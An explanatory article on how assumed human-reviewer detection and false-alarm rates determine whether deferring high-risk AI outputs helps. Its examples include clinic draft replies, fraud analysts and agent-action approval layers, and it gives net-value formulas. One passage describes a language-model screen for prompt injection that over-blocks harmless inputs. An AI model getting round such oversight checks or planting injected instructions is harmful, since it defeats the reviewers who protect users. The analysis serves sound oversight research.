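# How Assumptions About Human Reviewers Determine the Value of Deferring Risky AI Cases

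## Risk scores, deferral and the reviewer's chance of detection

Many automated systems decide most cases alone and defer the rest to a human reviewer. For example, a bank's fraud model approves ordinary card payments and holds a few for an analyst, and a software agent runs harmless commands but asks an engineer before it deletes a database. Systems usually choose which cases to defer using a risk score, the model's estimate of how likely a case is to be unsafe. Deferral prevents harm only if the reviewer recognises the unsafe cases. Most evaluations of such systems use an assumed rate of detection instead of a measured one, and their conclusions can depend on the rate chosen.

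### One message through the system

Some clinics already use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of this practice from 2023 to 2025, with live pilots mainly inside the message inbox of Epic, an electronic health records vendor. Clinicians in those pilots needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. A clinic therefore has a reason to send some drafts unread, and it needs a rule for choosing them.

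A patient writes that her knee hurts and asks whether she can take ibuprofen. The draft reply says she can, with food, for a few days. But she also takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. The draft is an unsafe case, meaning one that causes harm if it goes through unchanged. Nobody at the clinic knows this yet, and they have only the model's risk score, s, which is 0.12 for this draft.

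That score describes a group of drafts. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match the actual frequencies, about 12 of every 100 drafts scored 0.12 are unsafe, and this draft is one of them. A poorly calibrated model can still rank cases correctly. If every score were double what it should be, the riskiest drafts would still be at the top, but a clinic that treated the scores as probabilities would review far more drafts than it meant to.

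The clinic has set a threshold of 0.10. Drafts that score below it go straight to the patient, and the rest join the review queue, the set of cases that the deferral rule sends to reviewers. Some systems add a second, higher threshold, above which the software stops the case without human review. The ibuprofen draft scores 0.12, so it joins the queue and a nurse opens it. The nurse may check the medication list, see the warfarin and stop the draft, or may read a fluent paragraph with no visible error and send it.

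| | Reviewer stops the draft | Reviewer lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft is unsafe** | Detection: the patient gets a corrected reply | Miss: the patient takes ibuprofen with warfarin |
| **Draft is safe** | False alarm: the nurse rewrites a good reply and the patient waits | Correct release: the reply goes out, at the cost of the nurse's time |

The detection rate, from the top row, is the share of unsafe drafts in the queue that the reviewer stops. The false-alarm rate, from the bottom row, is the share of safe drafts that the reviewer wrongly stops. Overall accuracy combines the two rows, so it can be high even when the reviewer is useless. A nurse who approved everything would be right on 88% of the drafts scored 0.12 but would detect no unsafe ones. Both rates can also change with the score s, since errors may be more obvious in high-scoring drafts than in low-scoring ones. We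 therefore write the detection curve as d(s) and the false-alarm curve as f(s).

The table does not show what would have happened if the draft had never reached the nurse. A pharmacist might have asked the patient about her other medicines, or a spot check of sent replies might have found the error in time. Baseline detection, b(s), is the probability that something would catch the same unsafe case without deferral. It depends on what the clinic would otherwise do. If its doctors now read every draft, baseline detection may be high, and if all drafts would otherwise go out unread, it is probably low. Deferral should be credited only with the lift, which is the increase in the probability of detection over this baseline.

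### Reaching the queue and being recognised there

Deferral helps with an unsafe case only if the risk score puts the case in the review queue and the reviewer then recognises it as unsafe. Evaluators often report results for the routing step in words that sound like a claim about both steps.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, report results for a related task, the triage of incoming messages. The unsafe case is a message that describes a medical hazard and gets no response. They ran 13 tools, from keyword rules to large language models, on 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians had labelled every message, and 165 of the messages described a hazard. One proposed workflow gives each message a rough score, which is the number of tools that flag it.

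| Tools flagging | Handling | Messages | Hazards | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | No action | 244 | 10 | 4.1% |
| 2–3 | Clinician review | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% |
| 4–6 | Clinician review | 386 | 49 | 12.7% |
| 7–13 | Automatic escalation | 120 | 30 | 25.0% |

Messages with more flags are more often hazardous, but the flag count sorts the inbox less well than this suggests. The two review rows hold 1,636 messages, 82% of the total, and 7.6% of them are hazardous. That is slightly below the rate for the whole inbox, because automatic escalation has already removed the worst messages.

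Basu and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.939 for this workflow. Of the 165 hazards, 155 received two or more flags, and the researchers count all 155 as caught. But 125 of those are in the review rows, where a clinician still has to recognise them, and the study did not measure whether clinicians would. If every automatic escalation succeeds and clinicians recognise four in five of the hazards in their queue, the workflow catches 130 of 165, or 79%, just under the 80% floor the researchers set in advance. If clinicians recognise half, the workflow catches about 56% with the same flags.

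Routing can also fail on its own, and a reviewer cannot detect a hazard in a case that is never deferred. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.7, given similar labelled examples, flagged every hazard in 41 scenarios scripted by physicians but only 22% of the hazards in the real messages. Newer models have since replaced it, but the drop suggests that scripted tests can overstate how well a model flags real hazards. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes errors on cases that are ambiguous given the information the model has from errors on cases unlike anything in its training data. A model may get the second kind of case wrong without any sign of uncertainty.

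Whether a threshold helps depends on how the score orders the cases. Doku (2026) shows in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that making the threshold stricter never lowers accuracy on the cases that stay automatic if and only if no confidence band is more accurate than the cases above it. On film ratings split by date, however, a confidence signal based on the number of past observations violated this condition as often as random abstention did.

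*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical-audit questions, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and a threshold on that confidence decided which answers went to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the same 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Both were paired with the same hypothetical reviewer, so the gap comes largely from how well each system's confidence identified its own mistakes. It doesn't show what a real clinician would do with the cases.

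Some researchers explicitly separate the two matters. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) replayed deferral rules on past scans and counted the errors among cases that were not deferred. In one replay, these included 46 false negatives, malignant findings that the model had called benign. The paper also found that malignant cases were more common among deferred cases than in the whole cohort. It did not estimate what review would add, which depends on which readers see the scans, what further imaging they can order and how they settle disagreements. The researchers say that measuring this would require a prospective study or one with actual readers.

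The theory of deferral began with rules for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) derived the best such rule and related the system's error rate to the share of cases it rejects. Hendrickx and colleagues trace the reject option to this paper and to one by Hellman from the same year. In the usual version, each rejected case has a cost, such as the price of more medical tests or of a call-centre agent, two examples from Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri's *Learning with Rejection*. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer, in which the model either predicts or passes the case to a decision-maker, whose errors count towards the total. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the decision-maker has the same expected loss on every case, as a perfect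 one would. In their example, a melanoma model is unsure about unpigmented tumours, but should still predict if the doctor is even worse at diagnosing them.

### Why the reviewer's rate is usually an assumption

Madras and colleagues tested their method with a second classifier standing in for real doctors or judges, citing the "difficulty obtaining and evaluating real-life decision-making data". They gave this stand-in information that the first classifier lacked. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, it erred on 24% of cases, compared with 29% for the baseline model. To imitate inconsistent people, they flipped the stand-in's answers for one subgroup with 30% probability. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but it doesn't estimate how often a judge is right.

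An archive of past cases holds the model's scores and sometimes the outcomes. With both, an analyst can test any routing threshold, for example by counting the additional unsafe drafts that would enter the queue if the threshold fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The archive cannot show whether a nurse would have caught those drafts, because reviewer decisions exist only for cases that some earlier rule or habit sent to review, and a lower threshold brings in drafts that no nurse ever saw.

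Collecting the missing decisions takes expert time, so researchers assume a success rate for review instead. Chatrath and colleagues had 12,000 runs to evaluate, and clinicians did not review every case that the rules would have escalated. The researchers explicitly assumed that review resolves 90% of these cases, and they also tried other values. Under the 90% assumption, no policy in the study can exceed 90% reliability, however good the AI system is. They also point out that a more selective rule may send reviewers harder cases, which would make a single rate wrong for at least some of the thresholds being compared.

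Recorded outcomes are also less reliable than they look. Say the nurse approves the ibuprofen reply, and the log records a reviewed draft and a sent message. If the patient starts bleeding two weeks later and goes to a hospital across town, the clinic may never connect the two events, and the draft enters the data as a safe case that the nurse correctly released. Such errors make the nurse's detection rate look higher than it is. Suppose 100 unsafe drafts reach the queue, the nurse stops 60, and only 10 of the 40 misses are ever discovered. The log then contains 60 detections among 70 known unsafe drafts, a rate of 86%, when the true rate is 60%. Audits and planted test cases can avoid this problem, but they need to be planned before the cases arrive.

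Edit records are a poor substitute for measuring detection, although most drafting systems keep them. Studies of drafted replies commonly report edit distance, a measure of how much text changed. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the physician kept the draft's first paragraph and added details about the patient to the second. In another, the draft had 103 words and the physician sent 59. Neither change shows that the physician caught a hazard. The only edit that would have mattered to the patient with the sore knee, changing "you can take ibuprofen" to "you cannot take ibuprofen", adds three letters.

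The three physicians in Basu and colleagues' study worked independently and agreed well on which messages were hazardous (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study used their majority view to define a hazard, and a senior physician settled the remaining cases. Although the resulting labels are excellent, they cannot also show how well clinicians would detect hazards in the queue, where they would read about 800 of every 1,000 messages in the middle of a working day.

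*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of environmental AI, notes that many deferral evaluations assume a perfect reviewer, and uses simulation to show how that assumption can mislead. Without any review, the system was right on 92.7% of cases. The researchers then simulated imperfect reviewers using a deferral rule tuned for a perfect one. A reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy to 93.6%, while one who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. Review improved accuracy only if the reviewer was right more than 93.05% of the time, which was the model's own accuracy on the cases it escalated.

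## Ways to specify the detection curve

An evaluator without measurements of real reviewers must assume what happens to a case after deferral. Some published studies leave deferred cases out of their results, while others simulate a team of reviewers whose errors depend on the details of each case. The assumption often takes up only a line or two of a paper, but it can determine both the detection curve and the false-alarm curve.

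### No reviewer, or a perfect one

The weakest approach is to specify no detection curve. In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction*, Chhetri, Baitullah and Das (2026) trained models to sort Texas road crashes into three levels of severity. For one model, they withheld the predictions with the lowest confidence and computed the results on the rest. The model's macro-F1, which averages performance over the three levels, was 0.522 on all 718 test crashes and 0.560 when 144 were withheld for possible human review.

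The researchers say they assigned no outcomes to the deferred crashes and did not estimate how the whole process would perform. A reader who takes 0.560 as the performance of the whole process assumes that reviewers do about as well on the 144 least certain crashes as the model does on the other 574.

The benefit of deferral depends on how well reviewers classify those 144 deferred crashes. On its own, the model recognised 28 of the 73 fatal or severe crashes. With deferral, it recognised 21 of the 57 that it still classified, and the other 16 went to reviewers. The model alone had therefore recognised seven of those 16. If reviewers recognised all 16, the total would rise to 37 of 73. If they recognised fewer than seven, deferral would leave more fatal or severe crashes unrecognised than full automation did.

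Other researchers assume a perfect reviewer, with d(s) = 1 and f(s) = 0 at every score. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) does this for a system that sends cases between two thresholds to a person. Reviewing a case with probability p of being positive removes an expected error of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. That amount is never negative, so under this assumption extra review cannot reduce accuracy, and the best cases to review are those with p closest to 0.5.

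Muric and Minton also applied their method to a working system that decides whether two records describe the same entity. They report an F1 score above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to review. They had no correct labels for these pairs, so the score is an estimate rather than a measured result. They calculated it from the model's own probabilities, which they treated as calibrated, and assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. They assumed perfect reviewers so that reviewer error would not obscure the effects of the thresholds and the score distribution, which is reasonable for a study of thresholds.

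### One constant rate

The next simplest assumption is that the reviewer makes mistakes at a fixed rate. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* uses this assumption in a task where a model predicts whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. The reviewer is assumed to be right with probability a in every case, with errors independent of the true answer, and so is equally good at recognising warm and cool days. The value of a therefore determines both curves, with d(s) = a and f(s) = 1 − a. If a = 0.9, the reviewer recognises 90% of the warm days and wrongly flags 10% of the cool ones, at every score.

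A constant detection rate can also come with a very different false-alarm rate. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a control layer that can let a software agent's proposed action run, verify it, try it in a sandbox or ask a person to approve it. Human approval removes 96% of failures regardless of the risk score, so the detection curve is flat at 0.96. It never blocks a correct action, so the false-alarm rate is zero. The researchers' notation lets each check's effectiveness vary with the tool and the action, but their simulator uses one constant per check. They state that "intervention effectiveness is assumed, not measured". When they halved the effectiveness of every check, the share of runs with a harmful side effect rose from 7% to 21%.

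At the other extreme, a reviewer can act without any judgement. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, studied how successful treatment can make a hospital model look wrong afterwards. When the model raises an alert about an untreated patient, their simulated clinician treats the patient with a fixed probability, whether or not the patient would have come to harm. Among the patients with alerts, d(s) and f(s) are therefore equal. At a detection rate of 90%, the false-alarm rate would be 10% for the river reviewer, zero for the person approving software actions, and 90% for this clinician.

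Chatrath and colleagues also assumed a constant rate for review, 90%, which does not separate misses from false alarms. They tried values from 80% to 100%. Higher values let their procedure use a lower confidence threshold and accept more automatic answers, so the assumption affected which cases went to a reviewer.

### Simulated clinicians who follow rules

A constant rate is the same for every case. One alternative is to write rules for how a reviewer behaves, based on earlier studies of real reviewers. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, did this for emergency clinicians who receive advice from a model. They asked whether a second model, the auditor, should hide advice that is probably wrong. Unlike in deferral, the clinician sees every patient, but the researchers' data had a similar gap. Hospital records contained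 the clinicians' original decisions but not their responses to the advice, so the researchers had to simulate those responses.

The researchers used two rules for how a clinician responds to the model's prediction. Under the first, the clinician always accepts the prediction if the patient is elderly, takes many medicines, has at least five chronic conditions or arrives with a severe complaint, and accepts it 20% of the time for all other patients. The researchers based this on a study of which computer alerts clinicians accept and on advice from an emergency physician on the team. Under the second rule, the clinician changes a decision only if the model predicts a worse outcome. For example, the clinician may admit a patient who was about to go home, but will not discharge a patient because of the prediction.

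Acceptance under these rules doesn't depend on whether the model is right. The clinician ignores four out of five correct warnings about a healthy 40-year-old and accepts every false warning about a frail 80-year-old. Because advice can only make a decision more cautious, it can add false alarms but never remove one. The results closely follow the quality of the advice. In one discharge task, the clinicians' own decisions had an AUROC of 0.905 (a measure of how well decisions separate high-risk from low-risk patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model's AUROC was 0.814, and clinicians who received all its advice also dropped to 0.814. With an artificial model that was right 95% of the time, they rose to 0.970. Brown and colleagues varied the 20% rate and found largely the same pattern, but they did not test changing or removing any of the rules.

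Rules about patients also imply a curve over the risk score. Suppose 30% of patients scored 0.1 and 80% of those scored 0.6 meet the criteria for automatic acceptance, and the clinician accepts 20% of the remaining warnings at each score. The clinician then accepts 44% of all warnings at the lower score and 84% at the higher one. Acceptance rises with the score, even though the clinician never looks at it, because frail patients tend to have higher scores. In any detection curve, d(s) is similarly an average over all the unsafe cases with score s, some of which may be much easier to recognise than others.

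*HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) replaces fixed rules with a formula. This synthetic benchmark contains 15,000 decisions from healthcare, cybersecurity and networks of connected devices, in which simulated users accept or override recommendations. The probability of an override falls as the system's confidence and the user's trust rise. It is higher for experts in risky situations, and a constant of 0.02 allows for random overrides. When trust, explanation quality and risk tolerance are all 0.5, a user with expertise 0.8 in a situation with risk 0.7 overrides 25% of recommendations made with confidence 0.6 and 6% of those made with confidence 0.9. Users with low expertise never override more than 4%.

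The user cannot tell when a particular recommendation is wrong. They override wrong recommendations more often only because those tend to have lower confidence. Expertise matters mostly after the override, by raising the probability that the user's own choice succeeds, to about 78% for the user in this example.

### Curves over the score

An evaluator can also write the detection curve directly as a function of s. The table shows four simple shapes, with parameters invented for illustration.

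| Shape | Formula | Example parameters | d(0.12) | d(0.30) | d(0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | d(s) = c | c = 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Step | d(s) = c₁ if s < s₀, otherwise c₂ | c₁ = 0.30, c₂ = 0.80, s₀ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Linear | d(s) = c + bs | c = 0.20, b = 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Logistic | d(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − s₀))) | k = 10, s₀ = 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

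A reviewer has a 60% chance of catching the ibuprofen draft (score 0.12) under the flat curve and a 14% chance under the logistic curve.

A step curve suits a reviewer whose behaviour changes at a known score, perhaps because the software marks every draft above 0.25 in red. Step-like reviewers are common in research on deferral, but the step usually depends on the type of case. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a dataset of simulated fraud analysts, describes an example by Mozannar and Sontag. Their simulated expert labels images from ten classes, with perfect accuracy on some and random guesses on the others. The criticism of such simulated experts is that real people's errors depend on how difficult each case is, and seldom on one property alone.

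In the linear curve, c is the detection rate at score 0, and b is the increase from score 0 to score 1. A steeper line than the one in the table would rise above 1, so the evaluator would have to cap it there. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* uses a straight line to relate reliance, meaning how far people follow an AI system's advice, to the system's overall accuracy. It bases the line on three randomised experiments with 3,502 participants. The line doesn't give the slope of a detection curve, because it doesn't show how people treat high-scoring and low-scoring cases differently.

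The logistic curve has a midpoint s₀, where the reviewer detects half of the unsafe cases, and a steepness k. It stays between 0 and 1 without clipping. Its weakness is that a steep curve makes the reviewer almost perfect at high scores. With the parameters in the table, the reviewer detects 99.8% of unsafe cases at a score of 0.9, which hardly allows for cases missed because a nurse was interrupted halfway through a message.

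Perception researchers have a standard way of handling this. In a typical experiment, a participant reports whether a faint light or sound was present, and the psychometric function gives the probability of detection at each strength of the stimulus. With the risk score in place of the strength, it is:

d(s) = g + (1 − g − l)F(s)

Here F(s) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the logistic. The guess rate g is the probability of stopping an unsafe case when the reviewer has noticed nothing wrong. The lapse rate l is the probability of letting an unsafe case through even when the error is obvious, for instance by clicking the wrong button. The factor 1 − g − l is the range over which detection can vary with the score. If g = 0.05, l = 0.10 and F is the logistic curve from the table, detection is 17% at a score of 0.12 and 86% at 0.60, and it cannot exceed 90%.

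In some perception experiments the guess rate is known in advance. For example, a participant who has to choose between two answers will be right half the time by luck. A reviewer who can approve or stop each case has no fixed guess rate, so g depends on the reviewer's habits. The lapse rate matters most for the highest-scoring cases, since at l = 0.10 the reviewer lets through one in ten of them however obvious the error is. The lapse rate may also grow over a long shift, which a curve over s alone cannot represent.

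A more basic problem with borrowing this function is that a risk score, unlike the brightness of a light, does not affect how easy something is to see. The score estimates how likely a case is to be unsafe, and a likely error can still be hard to see. Whether F(s) should rise at all is therefore an empirical question.

A rising curve means that reviewers recognise unsafe cases more easily when the model scores them highly. This is plausible if the model and the reviewer respond to the same signs, such as a recommendation of ten times the normal dose, or if the reviewer sees the high score and reads more carefully. A flat curve means that reviewers are equally likely to recognise an unsafe case whatever its score. Researchers often choose a flat curve because they have no data, but it is still a substantive assumption.

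With a falling curve, reviewers do worst on the cases that the model scores as most dangerous. For example, a model might give high scores to replies for patients who take twelve medicines, because their medicines often interact, and a nurse might find these same replies hardest to check. To get a falling curve from the formula, the evaluator replaces F(s) with 1 − F(s). The direction matters when a clinic lowers its threshold, which adds lower-scoring drafts to the queue. The nurse is less likely to catch errors in these drafts than in those already in the queue if the curve rises, and more likely if it falls.

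### FiFAR's synthetic fraud analysts

The richest specifications let detection depend on both the score and the details of the case. Alves and colleagues built 50 synthetic analysts to review bank account applications, using a public dataset of one million artificial applications modelled on real ones. Madras and colleagues had used a second classifier as the reviewer, but Alves and colleagues decided against this. Two classifiers trained by the same method on mostly the same information may agree more often than a model and a person would.

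Each synthetic analyst starts from the correct answer and then gets it wrong with a certain probability. To calculate that probability, Alves and colleagues first combine the application's features, x, and a rescaled version of the model's score, M, into one number:

z = (w·x + w_M M) / √(w·w + w_M²)

The weights w and w_M determine how much each feature and the score matter to this analyst. Two equations then give the two kinds of error:

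P(false alarm) = σ(β₀ − αz)

P(miss) = σ(β₁ + αz)

The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. Detection is 1 minus the probability of a miss.

The base parameters β₀ and β₁ set the error rates for a case with z = 0. A value of 0 gives an error rate of 50%, and a value of −2 gives 12%. The parameter α controls how much the error rates vary from case to case. If α is 0, the features and the score have no effect, and both curves are flat. Because of the division by the square root, only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so doubling all of them changes nothing. If w_M is large compared with the feature weights, the analyst's errors depend mainly on the model's score.

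The rescaling is there because fraud is rare and most scores are low. Alves and colleagues chose a threshold of t = 0.051, at which the model wrongly flags 5% of legitimate applications and catches 57.9% of the fraudulent ones. They then stretched the scores on either side of it:

M = (s − t) / 2t when s ≤ t

M = (s − t) / 2(1 − t) when s > t

A score of 0 becomes −0.5, a score at the threshold becomes 0 and a score of 1 becomes 0.5.

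For example, an analyst might look only at the score, with all the feature weights and β₁ equal to 0, α equal to 4 and w_M negative. The size of w_M cancels out, so z = −M and the probability of a miss is σ(−4M).

| Model's score, s | Rescaled score, M | Probability of a miss | Detection, d(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.026 | −0.25 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.051 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
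| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The sign of the score weight is easy to get backwards. The miss equation adds αz, so a positive weight would make misses more likely as the score rises. An analyst who becomes more suspicious at higher scores therefore needs a negative weight. With a positive weight, the same analyst would detect 88% of the fraud at a score of 0 and 12% at a score of 1.

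The curve makes half of its rise between scores of 0 and 0.051, and it is almost 19 times as steep just below the threshold as just above it. In the simplest deferral method that Alves and colleagues tested, the system automatically declines the top 5% of applications and passes the next highest to simulated analysts. Most of the applications that analysts receive score below the threshold, where a small difference in score considerably changes an analyst's error rates.

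The 50 analysts fall into four groups. The standard analysts use the model's score and about twelve features each. A second group is more likely to wrongly reject older customers, a third relies on fewer features, and a fourth is heavily swayed by the model's score. On average, all four groups have similar detection and false-alarm rates, but the simplest deferral method did much better with some groups than with others. Loss is the number of missed frauds plus a small penalty for each false alarm. Full automation gave a loss of 918. Review by standard analysts lowered it to about 740, but review by analysts who were swayed by the model lowered it only to about 815, probably because they repeated many of the model's mistakes.

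These simulated analysts still rest on strong assumptions. Their error probabilities can only rise or only fall with each feature, so an analyst cannot do worst on middling cases. A simulation can also assume that the analysts are useful. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) uses the same error equations for teams of nine analysts. It first draws an average cost for each analyst's decisions, then solves for the values of β₀ and β₁ that produce it. It requires every analyst to do better, on average, than a system that rejects every flagged application. The paper's experiments can compare ways of distributing work among such analysts, but they cannot show whether real analysts meet that requirement.

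### Why detection needs a false-alarm curve

A reviewer who stops every case has a perfect detection curve, with d(s) = 1 at all scores. The review is still worthless, because the reviewer also stops every safe case, so f(s) = 1.

Something close to this happened in *From Detection to Decision* (2026), where the reviewer was a language model that checked inputs for prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads. The researchers set the reviewer's threshold mainly to avoid misses, and on the data they used to set it, the reviewer wrongly flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs. In the later test, the whole system reached a miss rate of 1% only when it sent more than 91.8% of inputs to the reviewer. At that point, the system wrongly blocked between 41% and 46% of harmless inputs.

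The score-only fraud analyst has a less obvious version of the same problem. If β₀ is also 0, the false-alarm probability is σ(4M), which is 0.12 at a score of 0, 0.50 at the threshold and 0.88 at a score of 1. These are the same as the analyst's detection rates. At any given score, the analyst stops the same share of legitimate applications as fraudulent ones, so the decision adds no information beyond the model's score.

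A little algebra shows which parameters make an analyst useful. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Taking logarithms of the odds in FiFAR's two equations gives, for any application:

log-odds of detection − log-odds of a false alarm = −(β₀ + β₁)

The score, the features and α have all cancelled out. They change how readily an analyst stops an application, but only the base parameters change how well the analyst tells fraud from honest applications with the same features and score. Lowering both base parameters from 0 to −2 gives a much better analyst:

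| Model's score | Detection, β₀ = β₁ = 0 | False alarms, β₀ = β₁ = 0 | Detection, β₀ = β₁ = −2 | False alarms, β₀ = β₁ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.051 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

In these equations, any feature that makes an analyst stop more fraud also makes them stop more honest applications with that feature. So no FiFAR analyst can be a true specialist, such as someone who knows forged payslips well and might catch more of them without rejecting more genuine ones.

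A reviewer who stops 5% of cases at random will also stop 5% of the safe ones. An evaluator who sets the guess rate in the psychometric function to g = 0.05 but leaves the false-alarm rate at zero therefore treats lucky guesses as skill.

Many studies avoid a second curve by reporting a single accuracy figure. With calibrated scores, a reviewer's accuracy on cases with score s is:

accuracy = s × d(s) + (1 − s) × (1 − f(s))

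At low scores most cases are safe, so accuracy depends mainly on how a reviewer handles safe cases, and very different reviewers can have the same accuracy. Suppose two nurses each review 1,000 drafts scored 0.12, of which 120 are unsafe, and each judges 900 correctly. The first nurse has equal error rates on safe and unsafe drafts, as in the river study, so she misses 12 unsafe drafts and wrongly stops 88 safe ones. The second misses 90 unsafe drafts and wrongly stops 10 safe ones. Both are 90% accurate, but the second lets through more than seven times as many unsafe drafts.

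Accuracy can even rise while detection falls. In the 2024 paper, Alves and colleagues created a separate team of analysts for each assumed cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. The decisions they report for three of these teams, all reviewing alerts from a model set to flag 5% of legitimate applications, work out as follows:

| Cost of a false alarm relative to a miss | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
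|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0114 | 69.5% | 97% | 34% |
| 0.057 | 73.1% | 83% | 28% |
| 0.285 | 77.5% | 51% | 19% |

The third team is the most accurate but misses almost half of the fraud. That may be acceptable if wrongly refusing an honest customer is expensive, the situation the researchers created this team for. But someone who saw only the accuracy column would pick it for every bank.

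## Computing the value of deferral from a detection curve

An evaluator can calculate the value of deferral from a detection curve, a false-alarm curve and a few prices. For each case in the queue, the evaluator subtracts the expected cost with review from the expected cost without it, then adds up the differences.

### The net-value formula

Let p(s) be the chance that a case with score s is unsafe, which equals s if the model is calibrated. Let H be the harm from an unsafe case that nobody catches, F the loss from wrongly stopping a safe case, and c the cost of one review. Let f₀(s) be the false-alarm rate without deferral, since an automatic filter, for example, may still stop some safe cases.

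Without deferral, the expected cost of the case is:

H p(s)(1 − b(s)) + F(1 − p(s)) f₀(s)

With deferral, the reviewer's error rates replace the baseline ones, and the clinic pays for the review:

H p(s)(1 − d(s)) + F(1 − p(s)) f(s) + c

Subtracting the second cost from the first gives the value of reviewing the case:

v(s) = H p(s)(d(s) − b(s)) − F(1 − p(s))(f(s) − f₀(s)) − c

The net value of deferral is the sum of v(s) over all cases in the queue. Cases outside the queue add nothing, because deferral does not change what happens to them.

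The ibuprofen draft has a score of 0.12. Suppose a miss is as bad as the burden of 100 reviews and a false alarm is as bad as the burden of 3. The nurse detects 60% of such errors and wrongly stops 10% of good drafts. Baseline detection is 30%, and no good drafts are stopped without the review. In units of one review, the harm prevented is 100 × 0.12 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 3.6, the harm from false alarms is 3 × 0.88 × 0.10 = 0.26, and the burden of the review is 1, so the review's net value is about 2.3. If the nurse detected only 35% of the errors, the net value would be about −0.7.

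*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* makes the same comparison for river temperatures, also with costs of 100, 3 and 1, which it calls illustrative. Its baseline is the model's own decision. When the model calls a day cool, no warning goes out, so b and f₀ are both 0. When it calls a day warm, a warning always goes out, so both are 1, and a reviewer can help only by preventing a false alarm. With a perfect reviewer, it is therefore worth reviewing a "cool" day if the model has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a "warm" day only if that chance is above 33%.

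An imperfect reviewer widens this gap. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time on both warm and cool days, the threshold for "cool" days rises only to about 1.4%. But no "warm" day is worth reviewing, because the reviewer would sometimes cancel a correct warning, which costs 100, while removing a false alarm saves only 3. For any "warm" day to be worth reviewing, the reviewer would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

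The value of deferral depends as much on the relative costs of misses and reviews as on the detection curves. In the river study, the deferral system was 78% cheaper than full automation when a miss cost as much as 100 reviews. When a miss cost as much as 5 reviews, the system was slightly more expensive than full automation, even with a perfect reviewer.

Some research on deferral uses a simpler cost function. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) give an example in which consulting an expert costs a weight α if the expert is wrong, plus a fixed fee β. This treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which would be a poor approximation for the prompt-injection reviewer in *From Detection to Decision*, where the system wrongly blocked at least 41% of harmless inputs when it missed only 1% of attacks. If one input in 100 were an attack, the system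 would block about 40 harmless inputs for each attack. Even if, without the system, nothing would be blocked and every attack would succeed, an attack would have to be more than 40 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked input for the system to be worth using.

### An example with three risk bands

Suppose a clinic's model sorts 10,000 drafts into three bands, and baseline detection is 30% in each.

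| Risk band | Drafts | Unsafe drafts | Chance of being unsafe | Caught without deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% | 12 |
| Medium | 1,500 | 60 | 4% | 18 |
| High | 500 | 100 | 20% | 30 |

The clinic defers the medium and high bands, which hold 160 of the 200 unsafe drafts. The example leaves out false alarms to keep the arithmetic simple. The number of additional unsafe drafts caught in a band is the band's total multiplied by the lift. For instance, a reviewer who detects 50% of the 60 unsafe drafts in the medium band catches 60 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 12 more than the baseline.

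| Detection curve | Detection, medium | Detection, high | Additional caught, medium | Additional caught, high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 42 | 70 | 112 |
| Flat | 70% | 70% | 24 | 40 | 64 |
| Rising | 50% | 90% | 12 | 60 | 72 |
| Falling | 90% | 50% | 36 | 20 | 56 |

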